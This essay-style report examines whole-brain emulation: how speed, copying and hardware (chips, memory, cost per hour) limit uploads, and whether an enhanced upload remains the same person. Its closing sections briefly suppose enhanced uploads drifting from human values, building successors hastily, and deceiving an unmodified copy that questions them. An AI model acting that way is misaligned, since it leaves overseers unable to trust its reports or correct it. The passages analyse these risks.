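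It is less clear what speed would do for an average person who could not find such a proof in a lifetime. Bostrom (1997) raised this problem in *Genius dogs*, a mailing-list post, noting that anyone of normal intelligence with enough scrap paper, time and patience can act as a universal Turing machine, a device that can carry out any computation a computer can. Yudkowsky (1997) replied in *Re: Genius dogs* that a sped-up human brain would be superintelligent if intelligence means the number of operations performed, but not by his own definition of "smartness". Bostrom repeated the point about scrap paper in his 2003 text and concluded that the line between weak and strong superintelligence may not be sharp.

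The scrap-paper argument is correct in principle but makes little practical difference for a mind running 1,000 times faster. A patient person could find any formal proof by writing out every possible string of symbols and checking each one. But a language with k symbols has k^n strings of length n, so checking 1,000 times as many strings extends the search to strings only log 1,000 / log k symbols longer. If the language has ten symbols, that is three symbols longer, and a millionfold increase in speed would make it six.

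The person could instead work through a smarter program by hand. Suppose they do one arithmetic operation every ten seconds, or 100 a second after the speed-up. Carlsmith estimated that matching the brain takes 10^15 operations per second, so working through one second of the program would take them 10^13 seconds, or about 300,000 years. Even if they finished, the proof would be a result of the program's intelligence rather than their own.

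Speed would mainly give an average person time to study. They could spend decades learning mathematics, try thousands of approaches and keep careful notes. Nobody knows how much they could achieve this way, because nobody has had several centuries to work on one problem. Notes can partly make up for a limited ability to hold many ideas in mind at once, but perhaps not enough for the hardest proofs. Hanson also expects minds to become less flexible with experience, until ems can no longer compete after a few subjective centuries. At 1,000 times human speed, 300 subjective years pass in less than four months. The operators could then restart from an earlier backup, but it would have to relearn everything since then from the notes.

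Copies help in a different way. If one attempt at a proof has probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, a thousand independent attempts give a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If the chance is zero, more attempts don't help. Attempts by copies of one person would also be far from independent, because the copies start with the same knowledge and habits and will tend to try the same ideas. They could reduce this problem by studying different subjects before they begin. Hanson warned in 1994 that copies' lack of diversity might put them at a disadvantage in creative work, though he thought standardised workers might have an advantage in fields such as contract law.

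Copies also can't share work that has to happen in sequence. If a fraction s of a task is sequential, N workers need at least s + (1 − s)/N of the time one worker needs. When a tenth of the task is sequential, a thousand copies need at least about a tenth of the time one copy needs, while a single upload running 1,000 times faster needs only a thousandth. *Superintelligence 5* argues for this reason that a fast mind can generally do anything a comparable group can. The guide mentions a possible exception because groups often include people with varied knowledge and approaches, but copies of one person would lack this variety at first.

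Past growth in science doesn't settle how much a larger group can achieve. One commenter on the guide calculated that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A researcher who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said each new experiment was much harder than the last. In any case, a thousand average people would not be a collective superintelligence, since many companies already employ more people than that.

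A faster upload of an average person could work at a superhuman rate, and might well prove theorems the original never had time to prove. But speed and copying give little reason to expect proofs beyond what the person could understand with unlimited study.

### Chips and memory

The 2026 analysis that forecast emulation at least a year after human-level AI also estimated how much hardware uploads would need to run. It started from the more detailed of the 2025 report's two human brain models, which has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, and added lasting changes in synapses so that the upload could learn. The estimate is in H100s, Nvidia chips that AI companies use widely.

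A conventional simulation of an upload that doesn't learn would need about 200,000 H100s for the arithmetic alone, and moving data in and out of memory could require closer to a million. An event-driven simulation, which skips idle synapses, needs far less arithmetic and data movement. If it also used lower-precision numbers, about 5,000 chips could do the arithmetic, even for an upload that learns.

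Memory then becomes the limit, because the computer has to keep a record of every synapse whether or not it is active. At 32 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses need about 5.4 petabytes. Lower precision reduces this to about 3.5 petabytes. One H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the upload needs

3.5 × 10^15 bytes ÷ 8 × 10^10 bytes per chip ≈ 44,000 chips.

The analysis gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000. Its central figure of 20,000 assumes that engineers can leave out many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model would still work properly without them, and an upload's memories might depend on some of them.

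Memory has also improved more slowly than processing. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer in 2004, with El Capitan, which has about 42,400 times the processing speed but only about 540 times the memory capacity. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, about enough for one upload with all its synapses.

The table shows how many uploads the world's AI chips could run if each upload needed 20,000 H100s. The chip counts come from the *AI 2027* forecast.

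| End of year | AI chips, in H100 equivalents | Uploads using all of them | Uploads using 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 900 | 9 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 20 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 5,000 | 50 |

Hanson imagines an employer who makes a million copies of one worker. Running them all would take 20 billion H100 GPUs, 500 times as many as are forecast to exist at the end of 2026.

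### The speed limit

Electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons, according to *Superintelligence 5*. But the 2026 analysis concludes that an upload could run at only about five times human speed on current types of hardware, because each chip would have to simulate 4.3 million neurons.

The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 100 microseconds, and no chip can begin a step until all of them have finished the previous one. At N times human speed, the chips have 100/N microseconds to complete each step. A neuron in this model takes about 345 operations per step, and an H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^14 low-precision operations a second on this kind of work. The time each chip spends on neurons is therefore

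4.3 × 10^6 × 345 ÷ (1.3 × 10^14) ≈ 11 microseconds.

To run at five times human speed, the simulation must finish each step within 20 microseconds. The neurons take 11 of those, which leaves nine for synapses and for sending signals between chips. At ten times human speed, the limit is ten microseconds, less than the neurons alone require. At 100 times, it is one microsecond, about as long as it takes to send a message to another chip and get a reply.

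Operators could run the upload faster by using more chips, each simulating fewer neurons. With 40,000 chips, it might reach ten times human speed at twice the hourly cost, so each hour of its thinking would cost the same. This fits Hanson's expectation that cost will be roughly proportional to speed over a wide range. He expects this to hold up to about a million times human speed, but delays between chips would keep this design well below 100 times human speed.

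The chips may not need to wait for one another at every step. A signal often takes about a millisecond to pass from one neuron to another, so chips might be able to exchange signals once every several steps. This would ease the communication problem, but the arithmetic would still take 11 microseconds.

Hardware built for emulation could be much faster. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a dedicated circuit could probably compute whether a neuron fires using no more than about a thousand sequential transistor switches. At a billion switches a second, that takes one microsecond, while most neurons need at least five milliseconds between pulses. Such a circuit could run about 5,000 times faster than the neuron it copied, if signals also travel between circuits quickly enough.

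Giving every neuron its own circuit would take an enormous amount of hardware. The closest existing machines are neuromorphic computers, whose chips imitate networks of firing neurons. Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. About 1,300 of them would have as many synapses as a human brain, but their neurons are simpler than those in the 2026 estimate. Running Hanson's typical em at 1,000 times human speed therefore wouldn't violate any known physical limit, but it would require a new kind of computer.

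### What a year of work would cost

At $2 an hour for each chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. If an upload worked without rest for a calendar year at five times human speed, the result would be:

- Work done: 8,760 hours × 5 = 43,800 hours, or about 22 working years of 2,000 hours.
- Cost: 8,760 hours × $40,000 = about $350 million.
- Cost per hour of work: $40,000 ÷ 5 = $8,000.

A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so hiring one for the same 22 working years would cost about $8.8 million. The upload costs 40 times as much but finishes in one year. A project could usually save time more cheaply by hiring several people, unless the work had to happen in sequence or needed one particular mind.

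The example leaves out sleep, which an accurate copy of a brain would probably need. If the upload worked 12 hours in each subjective day, as Hanson expects of ems, an hour of work would cost $16,000. The operators could avoid paying for rest by starting each day with the same well-rested copy, like one of Hanson's spurs. But each new copy would have no memory of the previous day's work, so the upload could not build expertise over 22 years.

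Slowing the upload down would save nothing, since its synapses take up the same amount of memory at any speed. At human speed, an hour of its work would cost the full $40,000. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* likewise notes that once memory is the main cost, halving an emulation's speed barely reduces the bill. Using older figures, Hanson expected memory to become the main cost at around a ten-billionth of human speed. In the 2026 estimate, memory already determines the number of chips at five times human speed. A very slow upload might still be cheap if its operators could keep it in slower, less expensive memory.

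These prices change what follows from Hanson's argument about wages. Competition between copies can push wages down only as far as the cost of running them. At $8,000 an hour, an upload would cost $16 million per working year, so employers would run uploads only for jobs worth more than that, and most people would not lose their jobs to them. The price of hardware would have to fall 40-fold for an upload to cost the same as a senior professional. If the price halved every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed for computation, this would take about 13 years. It could take longer for uploads because memory has improved more slowly than processing.

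### Cheaper copies

The number of chips an upload needs depends mainly on how many synapses the model keeps and how many bytes each synapse takes. Its speed depends mainly on how much arithmetic each neuron requires. Simpler neuron models would therefore make an upload faster without greatly reducing the number of chips.

If leaky integrate-and-fire neurons turned out to be good enough, synapses would take up most of the remaining computation, because these neurons need roughly a hundredth of the arithmetic or less. By the analysis's figures for event-driven synapses, that comes to about 5 × 10^16 operations per second at human speed, while 20,000 chips can perform about 2.6 × 10^18. The upload could then run up to about 50 times faster than a person, provided that the rules for lasting change added little arithmetic and communication between chips kept up. It would still cost $40,000 an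 hour to run, but at top speed it would do about 50 hours of work in that time, so each hour of work would cost about $800, four times as much as the professional's.

A coarser model might also lose what makes one person's mind different from another's, as some participants in the 2007 workshop expected. It might then work as a generic human mind but not as an upload of a particular person.

Distillation is a more drastic way to cut costs. Developers would run the full emulation, record what it did, and train a cheaper artificial neural network to imitate it. One H100 has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations per second on the kind of arithmetic neural networks use, which matches Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. Judged by arithmetic alone, a distilled upload might run at human speed for a few dollars an hour, but memory could again raise the cost. Even at one byte per parameter,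 a network with the 3 × 10^14 parameters that Cotra assumed would fill the memory of almost 4,000 H100s.

The difficulty of distillation depends on what the network has to learn. If developers could divide the brain into regions and record every pulse passing between them, they would have plenty of data to train each part. With only the upload's words and actions, they would learn much less from each hour of running it. The 2026 analysis suggests that a network could probably learn to imitate the upload's next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable cost.

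Imitating how a person's beliefs and memories change over years is much harder, because the developers might have to run the full emulation for years of subjective time to get training data for the network. Emulating five years would take one calendar year and cost $350 million at the speed and price above. It might also amount to making someone live through five years to produce that data. The finished network would be only a simulation of the person, not an emulation.

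### Uploads and AI models on the same chips

AI models already have the advantages that speed and copying would give an upload, and they need far fewer chips. A copy of a leading AI model needs roughly 8 to 16 H100s, so the chips for one upload could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. If future models need 100 chips each, the same hardware could still run 200 copies.

A language model produces about 3,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to write a 2,000-word memo, which costs between 3 and 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. If a person would need three hours to write the same memo, an upload running at five times human speed would need 36 minutes, which costs $24,000, at least 250,000 times as much as the language model.

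This comparison leaves out the quality of the two memos, and an expert's memo might be worth much more. But emulation will probably arrive after human-level AI, so uploads would have to compete with models at least as capable as the people they copied. Distillation would narrow the cost gap, but a distilled upload would still have to reproduce human ways of thinking, while AI developers can use whatever method is cheapest.

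Uploads would keep an advantage only where people wanted a particular person. A family might want to talk to a relative, or a company might want its founder's judgement and private memories. Trust is a weaker reason to prefer an upload. Developers can inspect and test an AI model extensively before using it, while a small error in an upload's update rules could make it behave as if drunk. Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might change after years of running alone at five times human speed.

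## Whether an upload made smarter is still the person who was copied

Running an upload faster, or running many copies of it, leaves its mind unchanged. Quality superintelligence would require changing that mind, perhaps by enlarging its working memory or giving it a new way to reason about mathematics. According to the following argument, an upload changed this much would no longer be an upload:

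1. A system is an upload of a person only if it is the same as that person.
2. The person is not superhuman.
3. Whatever is the same as the person has the same abilities.
4. Therefore, a superhuman system is not an upload of that person.

As it stands, premise 3 would rule out learning, since an upload that takes a chemistry course can soon do things its original never could. The original could have taken the course too, so the argument is stronger if premise 3 is about potential, so that whatever is the same as the person can do only what the person could have done with the same experience and enough time. An upload that understood proofs its original could never have followed would fail this test.

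Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, reached a similar conclusion. He imagined uploaded people living among AI programs in a computer network where everyone has to earn the memory and computing time they use. The uploads are as clumsy as a diver in a heavy suit among dolphins, because each has a simulated body and has to experience data as objects it can see or handle. To compete, they would remove the simulated body and the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, then replace their innermost thought processes, bit by bit, with programs bought from AIs. The resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

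A mind could stop being human and still be the same person, like a prince in a fairy tale who turns into a frog. Moravec writes of people transforming "ourselves", which suggests he thought someone would survive the change. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, quotes Moravec's earlier view that a person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body". That view doesn't make clear whether the person survives once most of the pattern has been replaced.

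In *Future Minds*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2008) asks whether a person would survive enhancement. She points out that people who want superintelligence want it for themselves. An espresso machine is still the same machine after being switched off, but not after being melted. People, too, may have essential properties, which they cannot lose without ceasing to exist. If an enhancement removes one of these, the smarter mind belongs to someone else. Schneider argues that nobody should seek enhancement without knowing which properties are essential, though she doesn't claim that every superhuman mind has lost one.

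### Two meanings of "same"

Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, distinguishes qualitative identity from numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. Two copies of a book that match in every letter are qualitatively identical, but they are still two objects. Functional sameness, in which two minds work the same way, is a kind of qualitative identity, whereas personal identity is numerical.

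A copy that functions exactly like a person isn't necessarily that person. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would think and feel exactly as he does, but Chalmers would still die if someone killed him and spared the twin.

The argument works if "same" means functional sameness throughout. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, an emulation moves from one state to the next by the same rule as the brain. Given the same starting state and experiences, it will develop much the same abilities. If engineers improve the rule, the result is no longer an emulation of that brain. But this only settles what to call the improved system, not whether the person is still there.

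If "same" means personal identity throughout, premise 3 is false. When x and y are the same person, whatever is true of x at a given time is also true of y at that time:

x = y implies that P(x, t) is true exactly when P(y, t) is true.

What is true of a person at one time may not be true of them at another. A woman who reads Greek at 40 is the same person as the girl who couldn't read at four.

Restating premise 3 in terms of potential doesn't help the argument. If a person can survive being made superhuman, then superhuman ability was within that person's potential. Ruling this out requires assuming that nobody can survive such an enhancement, which the argument was supposed to prove.

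The argument seems convincing because it is easy to switch between two meanings of a word partway through. Someone hoping to live on as an upload will accept premise 1 if the word refers to personal identity, while premise 3 sounds right if it refers to functional sameness. The conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing in both premises.

No upload would match its original for long, so requiring it to keep matching is too strict a test of whether it is still the same person. Shores argues that even a replica of a specific person's mind would develop differently from the original over time, and people don't match their own earlier selves either. The most demanding kind of success in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap is "a continuation of the original mind", and a mind can continue while changing.

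### Theories of personal identity

Philosophers disagree about what keeps someone the same person over time. Chalmers describes biological, psychological and closest-continuer theories. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) adds soul-based theories and the view that there is no self.

| View | What keeps someone the same person | Is an exact upload that person? | Could the person become superhuman? |
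|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Their living brain or body survives | No | Yes, if someone improves the living brain |
| Psychological | Their memories, beliefs and character carry over from one time to the next | Yes, though having several copies causes problems | Yes, if each change preserves enough of these |
| Closest continuer | The later being is the closest successor to the earlier one | Only if the original brain is gone | Yes, as long as nobody else is a closer successor |
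| Soul | The same immaterial mind remains | Only if the soul moves to the computer | Yes, if the soul remains |
| No self | Nothing, because no lasting self exists | There is no lasting person to copy | A superhuman successor could exist, but nobody survives as that successor |

None of these views implies that a gain in ability by itself ends a person's life. On the biological view, which is the least favorable to uploading, an upload is not the person who was copied, whether its intelligence is ordinary or superhuman. But a person could become superhuman through drugs or gene therapy and still be the same person. Partly for this reason, Turner and Schneider provisionally recommend biological enhancements over those that replace brain tissue.

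Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34 percent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17 percent a biological one. Another 12 percent favoured the view that identity is a further fact, beyond any facts about body or psychology. The survey also asked about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, though it didn't ask about uploading. Overall, 38 percent thought the person would survive and 31 percent thought the person would die. The split was 67 percent to 22 percent among those with a psychological view, and 12 percent to 70 percent among those with a biological view.

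The psychological view has to allow for forgetting. Schneider retells a case that the philosopher Thomas Reid published in 1785. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, later captures an enemy flag as an officer, and eventually becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers capturing the flag but not the flogging. If being the same person means sharing memories, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general isn't the boy, which is impossible because if A is B and B is C, then A must be C.

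Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* avoids this problem by distinguishing connectedness from continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an event, keeping a belief or carrying out an intention. Continuity requires only an overlapping chain in which each stage has strong links to the next. The general is continuous with the boy through the officer, even though he has lost the direct memory.

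### Whether an exact upload is the person

If an exact upload isn't the person who was copied, making it smarter can't end that person's life, because the person already didn't survive the upload. So we need to know whether anyone survives uploading before we ask whether they would survive enhancement.

Survival presumably requires consciousness, and Chalmers argues that an accurate upload would be conscious. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals, so the person's behaviour never changes. Consciousness could vanish when one particular neuron is replaced, but it's hard to believe that so much depends on a single cell. It could fade gradually, but then the person would sincerely insist that nothing had changed while losing the experience of colour or sound. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that consciousness remains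 throughout.

People who hold the biological theory of consciousness, which Mandelbaum takes seriously, can accept that experience would fade gradually, strange as that is. Turner and Schneider suggest testing this by putting chips in parts of the brain that support consciousness and asking patients whether their experience has changed. The test could reveal a faulty chip. But if the chips sent exactly the same signals as the neurons, patients would give the same reports whether or not their experience had faded.

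Chalmers gives one argument against surviving an upload and one in favour. The argument against begins with a scan that leaves Dave's brain intact, so there are now two people, BioDave with the original brain and DigiDave in a computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and should keep Dave's house. If DigiDave isn't Dave when the brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain would make him Dave. Schneider uses the same reasoning to conclude that uploading doesn't preserve the person, since who someone is can't depend on whether somebody else is alive.

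A closest-continuer theorist accepts that whether DigiDave, the upload, is Dave can depend on whether BioDave, who has the original brain, still exists. Chalmers prefers a reply based on Parfit's discussion of fission, in which surgeons separate the halves of a brain and each half goes on working in its own body. The original person can't be identical to both of the resulting people, since they are not identical to each other. But Parfit thought the original was related to each of them in the way that matters for survival. If so, Dave could survive as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to either.

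In the argument for survival, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work the same way. After 100 months, the whole brain is artificial. If Dave survives each month, he survives all 100. Any one step seems unlikely to kill him, particularly as the brain loses cells and replaces its matter all the time. The surgeons could also do the same thing in a year, an hour or a minute, and Chalmers sees no obvious speed at which Dave would stop surviving. At the limit, they would replace the whole brain at once.

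Chalmers considers gradual uploading the safest method and is reasonably confident that people would survive it. He leans towards thinking that they would also survive a scan that destroys the brain, but says he would hesitate to have one. The most detailed scans work on dead tissue, so the method engineers are developing for whole-brain emulation is the one he is less sure about.

### Goldwater's objection and the type view

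In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) rejects Chalmers's case for uploading and compares uploading to sending a fax. The original paper stays where it is, and a machine at the other end prints the same information on a different sheet. A novel can survive this because it is an abstract object and any copy is as good as any other, but a painting is a particular physical thing, so even a perfect copy is still a copy. Goldwater argues that a mind could survive uploading only if minds are like novels. Chalmers doesn't treat them that way, so Goldwater considers Chalmers's argument unsound.

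Goldwater also thinks that the term "gradual uploading" confuses sending information with moving an object. The distinction helps to show that the doubtful step in Chalmers's argument is the one from fast replacement to instant copying, which is where Chalmers himself says a pessimist should attack it. Replacing a brain piece by piece is like restoring a painting. People often accept that a painting survives restoration, but it doesn't follow that it would survive if someone photographed it, burned it and printed the photograph.

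Turner and Schneider give another reason to doubt that minds are abstract. Minds exist in time and make things happen, whereas a program, considered as a list of instructions, has no location and causes nothing. If both they and Goldwater are right, nobody could survive uploading. A defender of the psychological view could answer that a running program is a concrete process, and that a scan causally links it to the original brain. The remaining dispute would be whether this causal link is the right kind for the person to survive.

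Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that uploading raises no harder problems of identity than the transfers between bodies that philosophers have long discussed. He distinguishes a type, such as the novel *Ulysses*, from its tokens, the individual copies, and treats people as partly like novels in this respect. Uploading destroys or leaves behind the original token but preserves the type, which Walker thinks people may have good reason to value.

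Hauskeller objects that a mind needs a self, as a book needs a reader. If two people are so absorbed in the same page of *Ulysses* that their thoughts are identical, there are still two readers. So an upload with the same type of mind as the person who was copied might not be the same self.

The argument against superhuman uploads is strongest on the type view, because a type is a pattern and enhancement changes the pattern. An edition of *Ulysses* that corrects thousands of misprints is still *Ulysses*, but one with a new plot probably isn't. It is hard to say how much a pattern can change before it becomes a different type. If a person's type is their exact pattern of thought, learning a phone number makes them someone else, but a type broad enough to allow for a lifetime of learning might also allow for a good deal of enhancement.

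### A child who grows up

Growing up is the most familiar example of a large gain in ability. A newborn must share very little cognition with the same person at 80. *Uploads Are Impossible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this comparison and suggests that the person's DNA is much more stable. On a biological view, the newborn and the 80-year-old are one person because they are the same organism. On Parfit's view, a chain of overlapping psychological links connects most of the person's life, though it may not reach back to birth.

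One could object that growing up is different because the changes come from the child's own nature. Schneider considers a similar rule, that an enhancement is safe if it imitates the way brains normally change. But she doubts that anyone could become superintelligent while following it. The rule might exclude a memory chip that helps someone through law school, or a new sense such as echolocation.

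The rule also seems too strict. Hauskeller discusses Kurzweil's story about Jack, who starts with cochlear implants to improve his hearing and later adds implants for vision and memory. Most people would agree that Jack survives the first operation, even though brains don't normally change by having an electronic device stimulate the nerves. Kurzweil expects us to say the same after each later operation, including the last, which replaces Jack's brain. Hauskeller doubts that Jack survives the last one, but his doubt is about copying and would remain even if the operation made Jack no smarter.

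### A person with perfect memory

Suppose an engineer gives an upload a perfect memory of everything that happens to it, and restores every old memory that had left a trace still present in the brain. No human has such a memory, so the upload is superhuman in this respect. On the psychological view, it is also more closely connected to its past than it was before, as Reid's general would be if the same enhancement let him remember being flogged as a boy.

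Turner and Schneider make a similar point about lifelogs, devices that record a person's experiences from that person's point of view. One example is SenseCam, a small camera worn around the neck. These recordings could strengthen psychological continuity by bringing back memories the person would otherwise have lost.

They are less sure about narrative theories, which hold that a person also needs a story that makes sense of their life. If a device selects the events and arranges the story, the result is more like a biography than an autobiography, and the person may do less of the work that is essential on this view. Someone who remembers every breakfast as clearly as their wedding might also find it harder to tell which events matter. The enhancement could then weaken identity through its effect on the story rather than by making the person superhuman.

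Deleting memories is more dangerous on the psychological view, even when it makes someone more capable. Schneider thinks erasing a few memories to remove bad habits at chess might be acceptable, but erasing all memories of childhood would clearly destroy something essential. Cases in between, such as erasing memories of a failed relationship, have no clear answer.

### A mind improved by 1 percent a month

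In Chalmers's 100-month example, Dave's brain parts are replaced with others that work the same way, so he never gets smarter. Suppose instead that each month engineers replace 1 percent of an upload's remaining original mental links with better ones, and that its ability, by some suitable measure, grows by 1 percent. After n months, its ability has multiplied by 1.01^n, and 0.99^n of the original links remain.

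| Time | Ability compared with the start | Original links remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.01 times | 99% |
| 69 months | 2 times | 50% |
| 100 months | 2.7 times | 37% |
| 25 years | 20 times | 5% |

Each month's mind keeps at least 99 percent of the previous month's links, so continuity is preserved throughout. But after 25 years almost none of the direct connections to the original mind remain. If only continuity matters, the person has survived and become superhuman. If direct connections matter too, as Parfit thought, the person has survived only to a small degree, perhaps about as much as a young child survives in the old man he becomes.

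An upload loses its connections to the person who was copied when engineers replace that person's memories, beliefs and attachments, not simply when it becomes smarter. Engineers who added new abilities and left those memories, beliefs and attachments in place could keep far more of the connections. Whether they could add much without disturbing what was already there is an empirical question that nobody has answered.

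Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a change to a completely different cognitive architecture, if engineers overhauled one component at a time and each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the last. Schneider, in *The Future of the Mind*, sees a problem with this kind of gradual change, and asks at what point someone who keeps adding enhancements stops being the same person.

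In her 2008 paper, Schneider applies this reasoning to replacing neurons 1 percent at a time. She takes it as settled that a duplicate built from a scan isn't the original person, and compares the fully replaced brain to that duplicate. Since the person survives at the beginning and is gone by the end, they should die at some point in between, but any such point would be absurd. She concludes that the psychological view is deeply mistaken.

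Her comparison with a duplicate is questionable, because the main reason for denying that a duplicate is the same person is that it can exist alongside the original. Gradual replacement normally leaves only one candidate, unless someone reassembles the discarded neurons. Still, the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't prove that the person survives, since childhood also ends without one. Survival could be a matter of degree, although Chalmers finds that idea counterintuitive.

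### Two merged minds

Merging threatens personal identity more than any of the other changes. Suppose engineers combine uploads of Anna and Ben into a single mind with both sets of memories. If the new mind were the same person as Anna and also the same person as Ben, Anna and Ben would have been the same person all along, which is false. So it can't be both of them, and if it draws equally on each, there is no reason to choose one over the other, so it would seem to be a new person.

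But identity fails because there were two people, so it would also fail if the merged mind were no smarter than Anna or Ben. The relation that Parfit cared about could still hold in part, since the new mind would remember both lives and might carry out some of both people's plans. Where their beliefs or loyalties conflicted, it would have to give some of them up.

Merging two copies of one upload that had spent a week apart would be much less disruptive. The copies would share nearly all their memories and character, and the merged mind would be strongly connected to the upload that existed before the copying. An upload might therefore study several subjects at once in separate copies and combine what they learned. Nobody knows whether engineers could combine the copies' memories, since each copy would have stored the week's experiences by changing some of the same synapses.

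Turner and Schneider imagine a product called "Merge" that enhances a customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud over five years. On the biological view, the customer dies at some point during the process. On the psychological view, the customer might survive, because the product adds to one person's mind instead of combining it with another's.

### What the claim costs if it is true

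Even if nobody survives becoming superhuman, engineers could still improve an upload of a physicist until it did better physics than any human. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum notes that emulation could lead to superintelligence without preserving personal identity.

People who want to become superintelligent themselves would lose the most. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that their position is unstable even if the psychological view is correct. They think uploading is possible because they regard a person as a pattern. But the paper, following Parfit, argues that surviving as oneself matters only if identity is something more than a pattern. The view that makes their plan possible would therefore remove the usual reason for wanting it.

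This dilemma is less serious for someone who mainly wants their projects and relationships to continue than for someone who wants to experience superintelligence personally. The first person may care that a future mind remembers their children and finishes their book, even if nothing else makes that mind theirs.

Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility" because philosophers have argued about identity for centuries and can't settle the question by experiment. An exact duplicate would believe it was the original, whichever theory was true. Turner and Schneider want regulators to require sellers of brain enhancements to tell customers about the dispute, much as many American hospitals require counselling before a genetic test.

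Unlike a person with a living brain, an upload could have one copy enhanced and leave another unchanged, so that its ordinary life would continue whatever happened to the enhanced copy. On Parfit's view, this would remove much of the risk. It might not be much comfort to the copy awaiting enhancement, since the procedure could still end that copy's existence.

### Improving an upload means understanding it

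Building a superhuman upload would also bring back a problem that emulation was supposed to avoid. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that human-level AI would soon lead to something smarter if people built it with an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to make more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

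Chalmers points out that better sex doesn't produce cleverer babies, so having children isn't obviously a method that can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Brain emulation has the same limitation, because once a copy is accurate, better copying only makes it more accurate. He concludes that emulation can't produce greater-than-human intelligence without help from another method. He doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence but, like Bostrom, expects that fast or numerous emulations could help to find such a method.

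According to non-organicism, engineers could copy a brain without knowing how the whole produces thought. But to improve the copy, for example by giving it a better grasp of geometry, they need to know which changes would help. Without that knowledge, they are like a programmer who can run a program but can't add a feature because they can't read the language it is written in.

Emulation would make the necessary research easier. Scientists could record every simulated neuron, change one part, run the same experience again and compare the results, a procedure that is impossible with a living brain. Chalmers expects this research to improve our understanding of cognition greatly. But it would be a new programme starting after the first emulation, and researchers might use its findings to build a better AI from scratch instead of improving the upload.

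Engineers could also proceed by trial and error, making many copies, altering each one slightly, keeping the copy that scored best on a test, and repeating. This requires much less understanding but would be expensive. At an estimated $8,000 per hour of thought for an upload on current chips, testing 1,000 altered copies for a 40-hour week would cost $320 million. Most random changes to a working brain would probably do harm, so if uploads are conscious, a single round might create hundreds of confused or suffering people.

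A test would also miss changes in qualities it didn't measure. A copy could score higher because it thought more clearly, or because it had stopped caring about anything except the test. In the second case, it would have lost much of the original person, and the score alone wouldn't show the loss.

### Whether an enhanced upload would keep human values

Some people prefer emulation to other kinds of AI because an upload would start with human values. Chalmers thinks that AI based on human brains would probably share the basic values of the people it came from, and that it may therefore be less risky. He expects some differences in values even without enhancement. For example, an upload with an ordinary desire to survive might come to care more about the welfare of uploads than the welfare of people with living brains.

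An upload should have human values because its brain works as a human brain does, so each change to how it works gives less reason to expect those values. Remaining the same person does not guarantee keeping the same values. People can become cruel or fanatical over a lifetime and still be the same people, so an upload that remained the same person through enhancement might also end up with very different values.

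Gradual change, which Chalmers considers the safest way to preserve a person, offers less protection during enhancement because many small steps can add up to a large change even if each preserves continuity. If each of 100 enhancements had a 99 percent chance of leaving an upload's values intact, and the risks were independent, the chance that all 100 did so would be about 37 percent. Chalmers says there is no guarantee that good values will last through to superintelligence, even if each system tries to pass them on. In an emergency, for instance, a system might build a more powerful successor without taking time to get its values right.

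The competitive pressure Moravec described would make this worse. His uploads buy one useful program after another to keep up, and without meaning to abandon human values, they end up with concerns as remote from ours as ours are from those of bacteria. An upload with no competitors could choose its enhancements more carefully.

An upload could keep its original's values exactly and still misuse abilities that the original never had. *Uploading*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that human beings are self-interested and that nobody should trust even the best of them with superhuman powers. Laws and police can control ordinary people partly because no one person is much more capable than everybody else.

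Chalmers also considers whether greater intelligence might improve values. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would be moral, so a smarter upload might become a better one. David Hume held that reason doesn't determine what anyone wants, so an upload could become far more intelligent and remain just as selfish. Chalmers leans towards Hume. If Kant was right, an enhanced upload might give up some of the original person's values for good reasons. This could disappoint people who wanted those values preserved, even if the change was a moral improvement.

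Chalmers advises going slowly with AI in general and studying each generation of systems before allowing the next. With uploads, an unmodified copy could help, since it would know the original's values firsthand and could question each enhanced version about its plans. But the enhanced versions would be increasingly able to deceive the copy, and eventually it might not understand their answers.
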